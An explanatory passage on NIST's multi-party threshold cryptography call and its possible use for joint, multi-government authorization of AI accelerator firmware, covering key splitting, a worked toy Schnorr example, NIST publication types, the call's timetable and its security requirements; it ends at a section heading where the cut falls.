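# NIST's Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography Project and Jointly Authorized AI Chip Firmware

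## How a signing key is split, and what NIST publishes

Threshold cryptography lets several parties use one secret key together without any of them having the whole key. Each party holds a piece, and a set number of parties must cooperate to sign or decrypt anything. They never put the pieces together, even while signing or decrypting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that writes cryptographic standards for the federal government, runs a project on these methods. The project's *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), known as the Threshold Call, asks cryptographers to submit designs, code and performance measurements.

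Such methods might matter for the firmware of the chips that train and run AI systems. Some proposals for international agreements on AI depend on the chips to report how their owners use them, and a government that relies on those reports will not want a rival to be able to change the chips' software on its own. Under joint firmware authorization, a chip would accept new firmware only if a set number of independent bodies had approved it. The bodies could share one key through a threshold scheme, or each could sign with its own key and the chip would count the valid signatures. Whether governments would want an officially vetted threshold standard before trusting a shared key depends on what splitting a key achieves and what a NIST publication commits anyone to.

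### Why a chip checks a signature before it runs firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a device's processors. On an AI accelerator (the specialised processor, usually a GPU, that does the arithmetic for AI models), it runs beneath the operating system and the customer's programs. Anyone who can replace it can switch off protections that the software above it relies on, and can make the chip report that nothing has changed. Chip designers therefore build their chips to reject firmware they have not signed.

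A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to compute a short value, the signature, from the message, here the firmware file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact file and that only the holder of the private key could have made it. The check fails if even one bit of the file changes.

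NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs work this way. A small security processor on the GPU starts from code in read-only memory and verifies a signature on the next piece of firmware before any other firmware runs, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. This fixed code and a fixed key make up the chip's root of trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through hardware, cites a RAND report that says the key material is built into the GPU as fuses during manufacture. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of these GPUs, says the purpose is to stop malicious firmware updates.

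### One key, one point of failure

The check works only if the private key stays secret. Anyone who gets a copy of the key can sign any firmware, and the chip will run it.

Signing keys for personal computer firmware have already leaked. In October 2025 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, warned that Clevo, which makes laptops and firmware for other brands, had shipped private signing keys inside a public update package. An attacker able to write to a machine's flash storage could use those keys to sign malicious firmware that the machine would trust from the start of boot. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, traced the leaked keys to 15 firmware images for devices of another brand, Gigabyte. They also reviewed a 2022 leak that exposed six keys and affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and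 Intel, and the 2023 ransomware attack on MSI, which exposed 27 keys for signing firmware images and four keys of the type that Clevo lost, the latter affecting 116 devices. Devices with leaked keys were still appearing in 2025, because the manufacturer fuses a hash (a short fingerprint) of the key data into the hardware and cannot easily change it. None of these machines was an AI accelerator, but an accelerator with a fused key hash and a single matching private key has the same weakness.

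Brandão and Peralta describe any party that holds a whole key as a "system-failure point", with integrity and availability at risk as well as confidentiality. The key may be stolen, or the holder may sign something it should not, or lose the key and be unable to sign at all. Between states, misuse is the bigger worry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how governments could check each other's compliance, lists the chip designer's usual authority to sign firmware updates as a key-management problem and concludes that the parties would need a secure way to revoke keys. Revocation limits the damage after a key is abused, while splitting the key makes abuse harder because no single holder can sign.

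### The two thresholds

In a threshold scheme, several parties carry out a cryptographic operation with a key that stays split among them. *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call* (Brandão, 2026) describes this as two steps, splitting the key into shares and then operating without recombining them. The participation threshold, k, is the number of parties that must take part for the operation to succeed. The corruption threshold, f, is the largest number of dishonest parties the scheme withstands. A scheme with n parties in total is called a "k-of-n" scheme.

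Any k parties can sign, so k dishonest parties can forge a signature, and f for forgery is at most k − 1. Some protocols tolerate fewer corrupt parties and need more than f + 1 participants, which is why k and f need separate names. Brandão and Peralta stress that f also depends on what one is trying to protect. In a 5-of-5 scheme, four corrupt parties cannot forge a signature, but a single one can block every signature by refusing to take part, so f is 4 for forgery and 0 for availability. In a 3-of-5 scheme, f is 2 for both.

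If rival governments signed firmware jointly, the choice of k would be more political than technical. Requiring unanimity would let any one government block any update, including an urgent security patch.

### A 2-of-3 signature by hand

The mechanism is easiest to see with numbers small enough to check by hand. This example uses a Schnorr signature, a type whose algebra is well suited to splitting, and works modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The successive powers of 2 modulo 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, and then they repeat. Because the cycle has eleven values, sums in the exponent work modulo 11.

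Let the private key be 7. Since 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13, the public key is 13. In this toy example, anybody can find 13 in the list above and count back to 7. Real systems use groups with about 2^250 elements, where no known practical method lets an ordinary computer recover the private key from the public key.

Secret sharing, in the form Adi Shamir published in 1979, can split a signing key so that any two of three parties can sign. The key is the height of a straight line at x = 0, and the line's slope is random. If the key is 7 and the slope is 3, the line is 7 + 3x, modulo 11. Party 1's share is the height at x = 1, which is 10. Party 2's is 13 at x = 2, which reduces to 2, and party 3's is 16 at x = 3, which reduces to 5. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because for each of the eleven possible keys,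 exactly one slope would give party 1 the share 10. For a larger threshold k, a polynomial of degree k − 1 replaces the line, and k points determine it.

Suppose parties 1 and 3 want to sign. Each needs a weight to multiply its share by, so that the weighted shares add up to the key. Lagrange interpolation, a standard formula, gives each weight as the other party's x divided by the difference between the other party's x and the party's own. Party 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1), or 3/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 leaves 1, so the weight is 3 × 6 = 18, which leaves 7. Party 3's weight is 1/(1 − 3), which works out to 5. As a check, 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves 7, the private key. In a real signing nobody computes this sum, because it would rebuild the key.

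Next, each party picks a nonce, a random number used only once, and publishes 2 to that power. Multiplying the published values gives R, the first half of the signature. Hashing R, the public key and the message then gives a number called the challenge, which is 5 in this example. Each party responds with its nonce plus challenge × weight × share.

| | Party 1 | Party 3 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
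| Share | 10 | 5 | never combined |
| Weight | 7 | 5 | |
| Secret nonce | 4 | 9 | never combined |
| Published value (mod 23) | 2^4 = 16 | 2^9 → 6 | R = 16 × 6 = 96 → 4 |
| Response (mod 11) | 4 + 5·7·10 = 354 → 2 | 9 + 5·5·5 = 134 → 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The signature is the pair R = 4 and response 4. A verifier checks that 2^response equals R × (public key)^challenge. The left side is 2^4 = 16. On the right, 13^5 leaves a remainder of 4, and 4 × 4 = 16, so the signature is valid.

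A Schnorr signing key can be split because the response is computed by multiplying the key by a public number and adding the nonce. Weighted pieces of the key therefore produce pieces of the response that add up to the full response. *Notes on Threshold EdDSA/Schnorr Signatures* (Brandão and Davidson, 2022) calls this property linearity and considers it very well suited to splitting. Signature algorithms without it take more work to split.

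If one person who knows the whole key signs the same message with the nonce 2, R is 2^2 = 4. The response is 2 + 5 × 7 = 37, which leaves a remainder of 4. This is the same signature as before, so the verifier cannot tell whether one signer or two produced it.

Unlike the toy example, real protocols must bind each party's nonce to the message and to the other signers' published values. Otherwise, an attacker who takes part in many signings at once can forge signatures. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies FROST for general use. FROST binds the nonces with a hash of the message, the public key and the full list of nonce commitments. Even with a single signer, reusing a nonce with a different challenge reveals the key. If the signer above used the nonce 2 again with the challenge 3,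 the response would be 1. Anybody could subtract the two responses (4 − 1 = 3), divide by the difference in the challenges (5 − 3 = 2) and get the key, since 3/2 modulo 11 is 7.

### Creating the key with no dealer

Whoever drew the line in that example knew the number 7. Cryptographers call such a person a trusted dealer. A dealer briefly brings back the single point of failure, and governments that distrust each other enough to split a key would be unlikely to agree on who should first hold the whole key.

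Distributed key generation (DKG) removes the dealer. Each party draws its own random line, sends every other party one point on it, and adds the points it receives to its own. Suppose party 1 draws 2 + x, party 2 draws 4 + 5x and party 3 draws 1 + 8x. At x = 1 the heights are 3, 9 and 9, which sum to 21, or 10 modulo 11, the same share party 1 had before. The sums at x = 2 and x = 3 give 2 and 5, because the three lines add up to 7 + 3x modulo 11. Each party also publishes 2 to the power of its own starting value, which gives 4, 16 and 2. Their product is 128, or 13 modulo 23, which is the public key. No party ever holds the private key, 7. Because a dishonest party could hand out bad points, in practice the parties also exchange commitments, which are published values that let each party check that the points it received are consistent.

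Some threshold protocols don't include a DKG. Connolly and colleagues leave key generation out of FROST's scope and give only a dealer version, in an appendix. Brandão and Peralta treat DKG as a separate category, which a team can submit alongside a signing scheme. A DKG always yields a new public key, so it suits chips whose keys the maker hasn't fused yet. An existing key can also be split into shares, but only with the help of someone who already has the whole key, and the other parties would have to take that holder's word that no copy survived.

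### Interchangeability

The identical signatures in the toy example illustrate interchangeability, the property that makes threshold schemes attractive for hardware. A threshold scheme is interchangeable when its output is accepted wherever ordinary single-signer output is. For signatures, this means that the standard verification algorithm accepts them, which is the test used on NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* project page. Brandão and Davidson note that an organisation can therefore start signing jointly without changing the verification code. A chip that checks one signature against one fused key would keep doing so.

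A threshold signature can be interchangeable with a standard one without being identical to it. EdDSA, a Schnorr-type algorithm that NIST has standardised, requires the signer to derive a nonce from the key and the message, so signing the same file twice gives the same signature. A threshold version with random nonces breaks that rule, but its signatures still pass verification because nobody can tell from a signature how the signer chose the nonce. Connolly and colleagues had good reason to prefer random nonces for FROST, since deriving them deterministically in a threshold scheme allows an attack that recovers the complete key.

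A threshold scheme for firmware has to match the algorithm that the chip already checks, so a protocol for Schnorr signatures is useless to a chip that expects RSA, an older and very widely used type. A threshold signature also hides how many parties signed and who they were. An inspector can see from separate signatures on the firmware which governments approved it, but a threshold signature requires someone to keep that record elsewhere, and the others have to trust it.

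### Signatures and quantum computers

A full-size version of the toy key would be secure because getting from 13 back to 7 would be hard. A large quantum computer could do that at any practical key size, and it could also break RSA. Cryptographers call an algorithm quantum-vulnerable if it is secure only against attackers who lack such a machine, and post-quantum if they believe it would resist one. Among the signature types that NIST has specified, Brandão classes EdDSA, ECDSA and RSA as quantum-vulnerable, and ML-DSA, LMS and XMSS as post-quantum. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), while LMS and XMSS are hash-based. The Linux kernel documentation describes a 3,072-bit RSA signature for Hopper and Blackwell firmware, so that signature is quantum-vulnerable.

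NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature algorithms by 2035, and Brandão and Peralta warn submitters that threshold versions will be disallowed too, except in combination with a post-quantum scheme. They also distinguish the signature from the protocol that produces it. A quantum-vulnerable protocol can produce a post-quantum signature, on the assumption that no attacker has a quantum computer while the parties run it. That assumption looks weak for a firmware key used for ten or fifteen years, because if the protocol sends secret shares under quantum-vulnerable encryption, an eavesdropper can store the messages now and decrypt them later.

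### What an IR, an SP and a FIPS commit anyone to

NIST's publication series differ greatly in force. Its *Publications* catalogue describes Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) as security standards, Special Publications (SP) as guidelines, technical specifications and recommendations, and Internal or Interagency Reports (IR) as reports of research findings, including background for FIPS and SPs.

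A FIPS needs the approval of the Secretary of Commerce. Federal agencies must follow it if its text makes it mandatory, and agency heads can no longer waive that requirement because a 2002 law removed the waiver procedure, according to NIST's *FIPS General Information* page. FIPS do not apply to national security systems. FIPS 204 specifies ML-DSA, and FIPS 186-5 specifies RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA signatures.

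According to NIST, agencies must follow an SP in the 800 series, which covers computer security, only if a statute, regulation or government policy requires it. This is true even of SPs that use the word "shall" throughout, because "shall" marks what an implementer must do to conform, not whether anyone has to conform. SPs can still be important in cryptography. For example, SP 800-208 specifies LMS and XMSS. Organisations outside the US federal government, including foreign governments, may adopt either series voluntarily, unless a contract or an overseer with its own authority requires them to.

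The Threshold Call is an IR, which is not binding, and its "shall" statements set conditions only for teams that want to submit. NIST lists five publications from the threshold project since 2019. Four are IRs, one of them still a draft from August 2022, and the fifth is a short bulletin. NIST has published no SP or FIPS on threshold schemes. A chip maker can cite a federal standard for the signature that its chip verifies, but a group of governments that wants to produce the same signature jointly has no NIST standard or recommendation to cite for its method.

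## From the first reports to the 2026 call

NIST began publishing on threshold schemes in 2018. Its early reports dealt with whether a standard was feasible and what it would have to cover. The Threshold Call of January 2026 is more practical and sets out what teams should submit and when, but many of its terms come from those reports.

### The reports of 2018 to 2022

NIST released its first report on the subject, IR 8214, as a draft in July 2018 and in final form in March 2019. NIST describes it as a structured approach to exploring threshold schemes for potential standardisation, along two tracks. The multi-party track covered schemes that separate parties run together, the kind governments would need for joint signing. The single-device track covered circuits that split a secret among their own parts to protect it from an attacker who measures the chip while it works. NIST has since moved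 the single-device track to a separate project.

IR 8214 left open how much a standard should specify. NIST could prescribe a specific technique in full, or define only what a scheme must achieve and leave the technique to designers. Either way, it would have to decide how freely designers may choose the parameters. In the preface to the 2026 call, Brandão and Peralta still list the choice between building blocks and whole protocols as an open question.

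Testing was the other big worry in 2019. A laboratory can test an ordinary algorithm by giving it a fixed input and comparing the output with a known answer. In a threshold protocol, several machines each generate fresh random numbers and exchange messages that may arrive in any order, so two correct runs can look quite different.

In April 2019 NIST published a short bulletin called *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*. It released a draft of its next report that November, titled *Towards NIST Standards for Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*. The final version, IR 8214A, appeared in July 2020 as *NIST Roadmap Toward Criteria for Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*. The new title reflected a more cautious plan, in which NIST would work out how to judge schemes before moving to standards.

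IR 8214A defined interchangeability as the Threshold Call uses it, and classified the ways parties can split the input or output as well as the key. Brandão and Peralta (2025) explain these modes in the second draft of the call. In the default mode, the parties split only the private key, and each sees the message and the signature. In the split-input mode, a client gives each signer a share of the message's hash, so no signer learns what it is signing. In the split-output mode, each party gets only a share of the result, which suits decryption when no single party should read the plaintext. A time-stamping service could combine split input and split output to keep its clients' documents private. Joint firmware authorization needs the default mode, because a government cannot meaningfully approve a file it cannot identify.

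NIST held a workshop on criteria in November 2020, and in 2021 it asked for written feedback on six topics: the scope of proposals, security definitions, types of adversary, the system model, threshold profiles and building blocks. A system model describes who takes part, how they exchange messages and what an attacker can do. A threshold profile gives the number of parties and the thresholds that a scheme supports. The 2026 call covers all six topics, but mostly leaves the choices to each team, which must justify them and meet minimum security requirements.

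IR 8214B, a draft from August 2022, covers only EdDSA and related Schnorr signatures. Its main influence on the call is the acceptance of random nonces. Standard EdDSA derives the nonce by hashing a secret, and a group that holds the secret in shares would have to compute that hash jointly. Brandão and Peralta note that a random nonce can be much more efficient. The call recommends the draft to teams working on signatures.

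### Two drafts and a government shutdown

NIST published the first draft of the Threshold Call on 25 January 2023 and invited comments on it. Brandão and Peralta told potential submitters to prepare early but to wait for the final version before sending schemes. In the announcement, *Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão (2023) asked for examples of real applications, views on which security properties to recommend, and notes on where ease of splitting a scheme among several parties conflicts with quantum resistance. Thirty-two people sent comments, and NIST held another workshop in September 2023.

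The next draft took 26 months and appeared on 27 March 2025. In *NISTIR 8214C 2pd (Second Public Draft) is published*, Brandão (2025) thanked the community for its patience and admitted that the update had taken longer than predicted. The draft again included an instruction not to submit yet.

NIST renamed the two halves of the call from Cat1 and Cat2 to Class N and Class S. For firmware signing, the most important change was that Class N now included the post-quantum algorithms NIST had since standardised, so a team could propose a threshold version of ML-DSA to produce a NIST-specified signature. NIST also added Ascon, a family of encryption and hashing algorithms for small devices, and dropped two specialised kinds of encryption from the scope.

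Brandão and Peralta also made submissions easier to prepare by requiring one parameter set instead of two, allowing code to rely on outside open-source libraries, and letting several subteams combine their schemes in one package. They turned an optional early abstract into a preview phase, added a period of public analysis, and asked teams to disclose patents.

The 2025 draft lists many revisions but does not connect them to the people who asked for them, so it is hard to say which comments led to which changes. The final call does directly cite one comment on the 2025 draft, which concerns the old problem of testing. Even if messages arrive in an unpredictable order, a tester can put one party into a known state, send it a known message, and check that it reacts as the specification requires. This does not test the whole protocol, but it gives a laboratory something repeatable to measure.

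NIST extended the comment period on the second draft from the end of April to 30 May 2025, and published the comments with its replies a month later. It then planned a virtual workshop for 17–20 November, where the first teams would present their plans, with talk proposals due on 3 November. On 31 October, Regenscheid (2025) told the project's mailing list in *MPTS Workshop and Preview Writeups* that a lapse in funding for the Department of Commerce had postponed both the workshop and the deadline. The threshold team could not answer email until the government reopened. The new deadline for the first plans was 12 January 2026.

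NIST's editorial board approved the final call on 15 January, and NIST published it on 20 January. The first 23 teams had already sent in their plans, which they could do because the second draft was close to the final text. Brandão (2026), in *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*, listed the main refinements as a third round of previews, an indexed list of requirements, a wider choice of open-source licences and a new structure for the package documents.

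Each of the 48 "shall" statements in the final call now has its own number, which makes the call much easier to use as a checklist. NIST encouraged teams to present a preview in the 2025 draft and requires one in the final call. It also replaced the draft's warning that it would eventually not recommend standalone threshold schemes for quantum-vulnerable algorithms with a planned ban on them. This change matters to any group planning to split an RSA firmware key.

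### What teams may propose

The call has eleven categories. Each Class N category covers algorithms that NIST has already specified, and the matching Class S category covers algorithms NIST has not specified that do the same job.

| Category | Job | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Signing | EdDSA, ECDSA, RSA, ML-DSA, and the hash-based SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS |
| N2 | Public-key encryption and decryption | RSA, ML-KEM |
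| N3 | Encryption with a shared key, hashing, message authentication | AES, Ascon, SHA-2, SHA-3 |
| N4 | Key generation | Elliptic-curve, RSA, lattice and hash-based keys; secret random bits |
| S1–S4 | The same four jobs | Signatures or ciphers designed to be easier to split |
| S5 | Fully homomorphic encryption | Computing on data while it stays encrypted |
| S6 | Zero-knowledge proofs of knowledge | Proving that one holds a private key without revealing it |
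| S7 | Gadgets | Components that help to build threshold schemes |

Joint firmware authorization would draw mainly on N1 and N4. Schemes in S6 and S7 need not be threshold schemes, but they are in scope because threshold protocols often depend on them, for instance when a party must prove that it computed its part of a signature honestly.

Requirement 10.1 makes interchangeability compulsory for N1, so the joint signature must pass the verification algorithm in the existing NIST standard. A team may reorganise the signing as it likes, for example by adding rounds of messages, preparing in advance or giving some parties special roles, but it may not change how signatures are verified.

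Brandão and Peralta describe three ways for a group to supply the randomness that many signature algorithms need. In the probabilistic mode, each party contributes fresh randomness, so signing the same file twice gives two different signatures. In the pseudorandom-per-quorum mode, the same group of signers always gets the same signature for the same file, but another group would get a different one. In the fully pseudorandom mode, every qualified group gets the same signature for the same file. Repeatable signatures require a more complex protocol, because each party has to prove that it derived its contribution correctly, or all of them have to compute the derivation jointly.

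A chip would accept any of the three, but repeatable signatures could still make inspection easier. If two groups of governments separately signed the same firmware in a probabilistic mode, the signed files would differ, and an inspector would have to separate the code from the signatures before comparing hashes. Signatures in one older RSA format, PKCS #1 v1.5, are always repeatable because each message has exactly one valid signature under a given key.

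Class S has a looser rule, but a team must explain what its algorithm offers that NIST's own do not, such as easier splitting, a different mathematical assumption, a useful extra property or better efficiency. The output must still be interchangeable with that of an ordinary single-party version, though that version is outside NIST's standards. A firmware scheme from S1 would therefore need a chip with a new verifier, and the chip's maker would have no federal standard to cite for the signature.

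In both classes, teams must seriously intend to propose something secure, feasible and likely to find real-world use. Brandão and Peralta add that a niche use is enough. Signing firmware for a handful of governments is such a use, so a team could build its case around it.

### What goes into a package

A package has four parts: a technical specification, a reference implementation, a report on experimental evaluation, and notes on patent claims.

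The specification must explain the design choices, describe the protocol in full, analyse its security, estimate the computing, memory and communication it requires, and cover deployment, including known or proposed applications. Outside cryptographers would attack this part first, and the call sets detailed conditions for the security analysis.

The reference implementation is working code, published in a public repository under an open-source licence. It has to compile and run on a well-equipped personal computer with sixteen processor cores, 64 gigabytes of memory, two terabytes of storage and a recent long-term support version of Ubuntu Linux. NIST wants each party to run as a separate process, so that the test resembles several machines rather than one program holding the whole key in memory. The code should put clarity before speed, though a team may add a faster version. The team must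 also provide scripts that build the code, measure its performance and check it against sample inputs and outputs. NIST does not require formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

The evaluation report includes measurements of memory, processing, data sent, number of messages and elapsed time. For a threshold scheme, the team must report at least one run in which every party is honest and one with at least one corrupted party. Readers can then see how cheating affects the other parties' performance, which they couldn't learn from honest runs alone.

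Some schemes may need more resources at full strength than the standard computer has. The team must then test them elsewhere and also run a "toy" version, with a lower security level, on the standard computer. Brandão and Peralta give the example of a scheme whose memory use grows with the square of the security level in bits. Dropping from 128 bits to 16 divides the level by 8 and the memory by 64, so the same computer can simulate 64 times as many parties. The toy version is too weak to protect a key, but running it tests the code and shows how the costs grow.

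In its patent notes, a team lists any patent or pending application, in any country, that might cover its scheme and belongs to a team member, employer or sponsor. If the team knows of none, it must say so. For at least three years, the team must update the notes and is expected to report newly discovered vulnerabilities. NIST lists 13 of the 60 previews as having patents or applications that may apply.

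The patent rule is about disclosure, so future users still face risks. Teams may mention what licences are available, but they do not have to offer one or search for patents held by third parties. Open-source licences settle who may copy the code, but some do not clearly cover patents. A consortium that adopted one of these schemes for firmware would still need its own patent search.

The call also requires that teams consist only of humans, who may use generative AI tools to help write the core code and to suggest improvements to their documents, such as grammar corrections, provided they review the output carefully. Team members need an expert understanding of every technique and parameter they have chosen. Each package document carries a standard statement that the team has fully reviewed its contents. Teams should identify any substantial portions made mainly by AI and credit the tool.

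The rules don't clearly cover a security proof found by an AI model. The permitted uses are code and suggestions about the writing, which would seem to exclude such a proof. But the disclosure rule covers large AI-made portions, though Brandão and Peralta's example is a picture. In practice, a team would have to understand the proof well enough to defend it, and NIST would depend largely on the team's own statement about where it came from.

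### Previews, packages and public analysis

Teams must submit a preview before they send NIST a finished package. The preview consists of a public talk and a written plan with at most six pages of main text. The plan names the team, lists the schemes and their categories, and outlines the intended code and tests. NIST posts the plans and the talks online. A team may revise its plan later, add or lose members, or merge its work with another team's.

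The main purpose is to let others see what is coming while it is still easy to change. Outsiders can point out errors and weaknesses before a scheme enters NIST's collection, and teams with overlapping ideas can join forces. In September 2026 the TALUS team, which is developing a threshold version of ML-DSA, edited the slides from its July talk to update the scheme's defence against a published attack that recovered the key from an earlier version, according to NIST's *TCPT2* (2026) page.

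In the package phase, a team may first submit a preliminary package. NIST checks it for completeness and tells the team within about 30 days what is missing. The team then submits the complete package. NIST expects to post accepted packages in a public repository about 30 days after the deadline.

In the public analysis phase that follows, NIST plans a series of seminars in which the teams present their schemes in depth, and it invites comments through the project's mailing list. Teams can announce flaws and corrections, and NIST may open periods for submitting updated packages. The phase ends with a NIST report that describes the collected schemes and assesses whether to start more focused processes.

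People outside the United States can participate. Brandão reported that more than 550 people from over 50 countries had registered by the first morning of the January 2026 workshop.

### Why NIST does not call it a competition

In his slides for that workshop, Brandão described the process as "not a competition for selection of a standard". NIST's earlier selection processes include its post-quantum project, which led to ML-DSA, and its lightweight cryptography project, which led to the Ascon standard. In conference slides from September 2023, NIST (2023) labelled both "standardization" and the threshold project "exploratory".

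In a selection process, the candidates do the same job behind the same interface, so cryptographers can compare their speed and security directly and NIST can eliminate the weaker ones round by round. But the Threshold Call sets no common number of parties, programming language or interface, and Brandão and Peralta decline to impose "apples-to-apples" criteria. Two schemes for the same signature may make different assumptions about how many signers are honest, and one may be faster only because it assumes more of them are, so ranking by speed would favor the scheme with the stronger assumption.

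The call has no finalists or winners. NIST can reject a package that is out of scope, technically not credible or unreasonably far from the requirements, but it can accept one that departs from some requirements for a good reason. Everything it accepts goes into the same collection of reference material. If a vendor advertised its scheme as "accepted by NIST", NIST would have checked only that the package was complete and basically credible, not that the scheme was safe to use.

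NIST intends to use the collection to support later recommendations, show which standard algorithms can be split in practice, take a first look at algorithms it has not considered before, and establish how ready post-quantum threshold schemes are. These uses do not include approving anything for deployment.

Some participants nonetheless talk about the process as if it were a competition. The abstract for the July 2026 talk on Trout++, a threshold ECDSA scheme, mentions further work to make it "a leading candidate for standardization". Another team referred to the "ongoing standardization of threshold signatures". They have some reason to, because if NIST later decides to write a recommendation, a scheme with a public specification, tested code and a year or two of outside scrutiny will be an obvious place to start.

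NIST has good reason to gather material first, because a premature standard could lock in a protocol that suits one setting and fails in others. But the delay hurts anyone who needs guidance soon. A group of governments choosing a firmware-signing scheme at the end of this process would have many documented options but no official ranking of them.

### The timetable

The final call scheduled three rounds of previews for the first half of 2026, packages for the autumn and a report for about 2027. The preview rounds ran late.

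| Step | Plan in January 2026 | Outcome by 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First previews | Plans by 12 January | Talks on 26–29 January |
| Second previews | Plans by 20 April | Talks on 7–8 July |
| Third previews | Plans by 22 June | Plans due 7 August; talks from 30 September to 13 October |
| Preliminary packages | 27 July to 7 September | Dates to be confirmed |
| Complete packages | 19 October | Date to be confirmed |
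| NIST report | About 2027 | Not yet due |

The last preview talk took place six days before complete packages were originally due. NIST (2026) stated on its page for the call that it would confirm the package deadlines only after the third round of talks. On 23 November the page still had that wording and no new dates. NIST had expected to release the required template for package documents in October, but it had not appeared either.

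NIST originally planned twelve weeks between opening preliminary submissions and the deadline for complete packages. If it keeps that interval and opens submissions in December 2026, complete packages would be due around March 2027, and NIST would post them about a month later. It could still publish a report in 2027, but outside cryptographers would then have well under a year to examine the schemes. The call lets NIST adjust the timetable, so it could also allow a longer analysis and publish later.

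## The security a submission must show

NIST will not rank the schemes it collects, so governments that wanted to use one would have to judge its security analysis themselves. In section 9 of the Threshold Call, Brandão and Peralta specify what that analysis must contain, and they add notes on threshold settings in an appendix. Suppose, for example, that seven states share a firmware-signing key, any five of them can sign, and a team has submitted the scheme the states plan to use.

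### Five of seven

A quorum is a group just large enough to sign. If five of seven states must sign, each quorum leaves out two, so there are 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 possible quorums. The more states are corrupt, the fewer quorums consist only of honest states.

| Corrupt states | Fully honest quorums | Can they forge by themselves? | Can they block signing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | No | They can only delay it |
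| 2 | 1 | No | They can only delay it |
| 3 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The corruption threshold f is therefore 4 for forgery and 2 for availability. The call requires teams to say which threshold protects which property and recommends that they describe what happens when a threshold is exceeded. Here, five colluding states could rebuild the key and sign anything without the other two noticing, and a chip with a fused public key would keep accepting their signatures.

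Brandão and Peralta suggest short labels, called threshold profiles, for common combinations of group size and f. Groups of four to eight parties are "small", and a scheme that tolerates corruption of at least half the parties has a "dishonest majority" profile. To resist forgery, the seven states would therefore need a "small, dishonest majority" scheme. For availability, the same arrangement falls in the "two-thirds honest majority" band, since two of seven is less than a third. A reviewer should also check that the proof covers f = 4, because a scheme can require five signers and still be secure only if most of the seven are honest.

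Group size also affects how much computation a protocol needs. In some protocols the work grows with the number of quorums, which is no problem with 21 quorums. If 33 of 64 parties had to sign, there would be about 1.8 × 10^18 quorums, too many for such a protocol to be usable.

### What the strength numbers mean

Every scheme must come with at least one set of parameters that gives about 128 bits of classical security, meaning that the best known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 operations. At a billion billion operations per second, that would take roughly eleven trillion years. Brandão and Peralta allow some slack, so an estimate of 125 bits can pass, although the attack then takes only an eighth as many operations. They also suggest a second set of parameters with 192 bits of security.

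A team that claims post-quantum security must reach at least category 1 of NIST's five security categories. A category 1 scheme should be at least as hard to break as AES-128, a standard cipher, even for an attacker with a quantum computer. Category 3 corresponds to AES-192 and category 5 to AES-256. The three sizes of ML-DSA are in categories 2, 3 and 5, so all three exceed the minimum.

The protocol may be weaker than the algorithm it implements. Brandão and Peralta give the example of a threshold version of AES-256 that has only 128 bits of classical security and no quantum resistance. Similarly, a protocol that produces signatures for the strongest parameter set of ML-DSA could be much easier to break than ML-DSA itself. The seven states should rely on the lower security level.

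Statistical security limits an attacker's chance of succeeding by luck, regardless of its computing power. The call requires about 40 bits from schemes that depend on it, which means that an attacker has at most a 1 in 2^40 chance (about 1 in 1.1 trillion) of breaking a security property in one run of the protocol. This is like having to guess 40 coin flips before the other parties make them. Because every new guess requires a new run with the other parties, 40 bits can be enough here, while 128 bits are needed against an attacker who can work alone and offline.

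Over 1,000 signing sessions, the chances add up to at most 1,000 / 2^40, or about 9 in 10 billion. The seven states could sign one firmware release a week for 19 years before reaching 1,000 sessions. This low bound is reassuring only if people start the sessions. If a corrupt state could trigger a million sessions a day, the bound after ten years would be about 1 in 300, and a failure might reveal a key that nobody can replace. The states should limit the number of sessions or ask for the 64 bits that NIST suggests as an option in its call. Using 64 bits would lower the 1 in 300 to about 2 in 10 billion.

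### Parties that break the rules

An actively corrupt party may send false values, send different values to different parties, or stop partway through the protocol. The call requires a proof that such parties cannot break the scheme's critical safety properties. Key secrecy is always critical, and so is unforgeability for signatures. States that expect each other to cheat would gain little from a proof that covered only parties who follow the protocol while trying to learn the others' secrets.

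A team can write the proof in two ways. It can define a game in which the attacker controls up to f parties, asks for signatures on files of its choice, and wins by producing a signature on a file nobody approved. The team then shows that anyone who could win could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The team can also compare the protocol with an imaginary incorruptible machine that holds the key, and show that an attacker can do no more against the protocol than against the machine.

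Brandão and Peralta can ask for a proof because cryptographers have well-developed methods for analysing such protocols. A threshold version of an established algorithm can often rely on assumptions that people have studied for years, whereas a new signature algorithm based on a new mathematical assumption would need to be tested by extensive attempts to break it.

The proof may still assume a trusted setup, honestly prepared inputs, or a reliable broadcast channel, which guarantees that all honest parties receive the same message. The seven states would have to provide whatever the proof assumes. For example, if it assumes correctly distributed shares, they would need a DKG with its own proof.

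The analysis should also cover several sessions running at once. Submitters of existing schemes may have less new work to do here, because *UC4Free! Existing Threshold Signatures are UC Secure* (2026) proves that a wide range of these schemes, including Schnorr schemes and some post-quantum ones, remain secure unchanged when they run alongside other protocols.

### Security with abort

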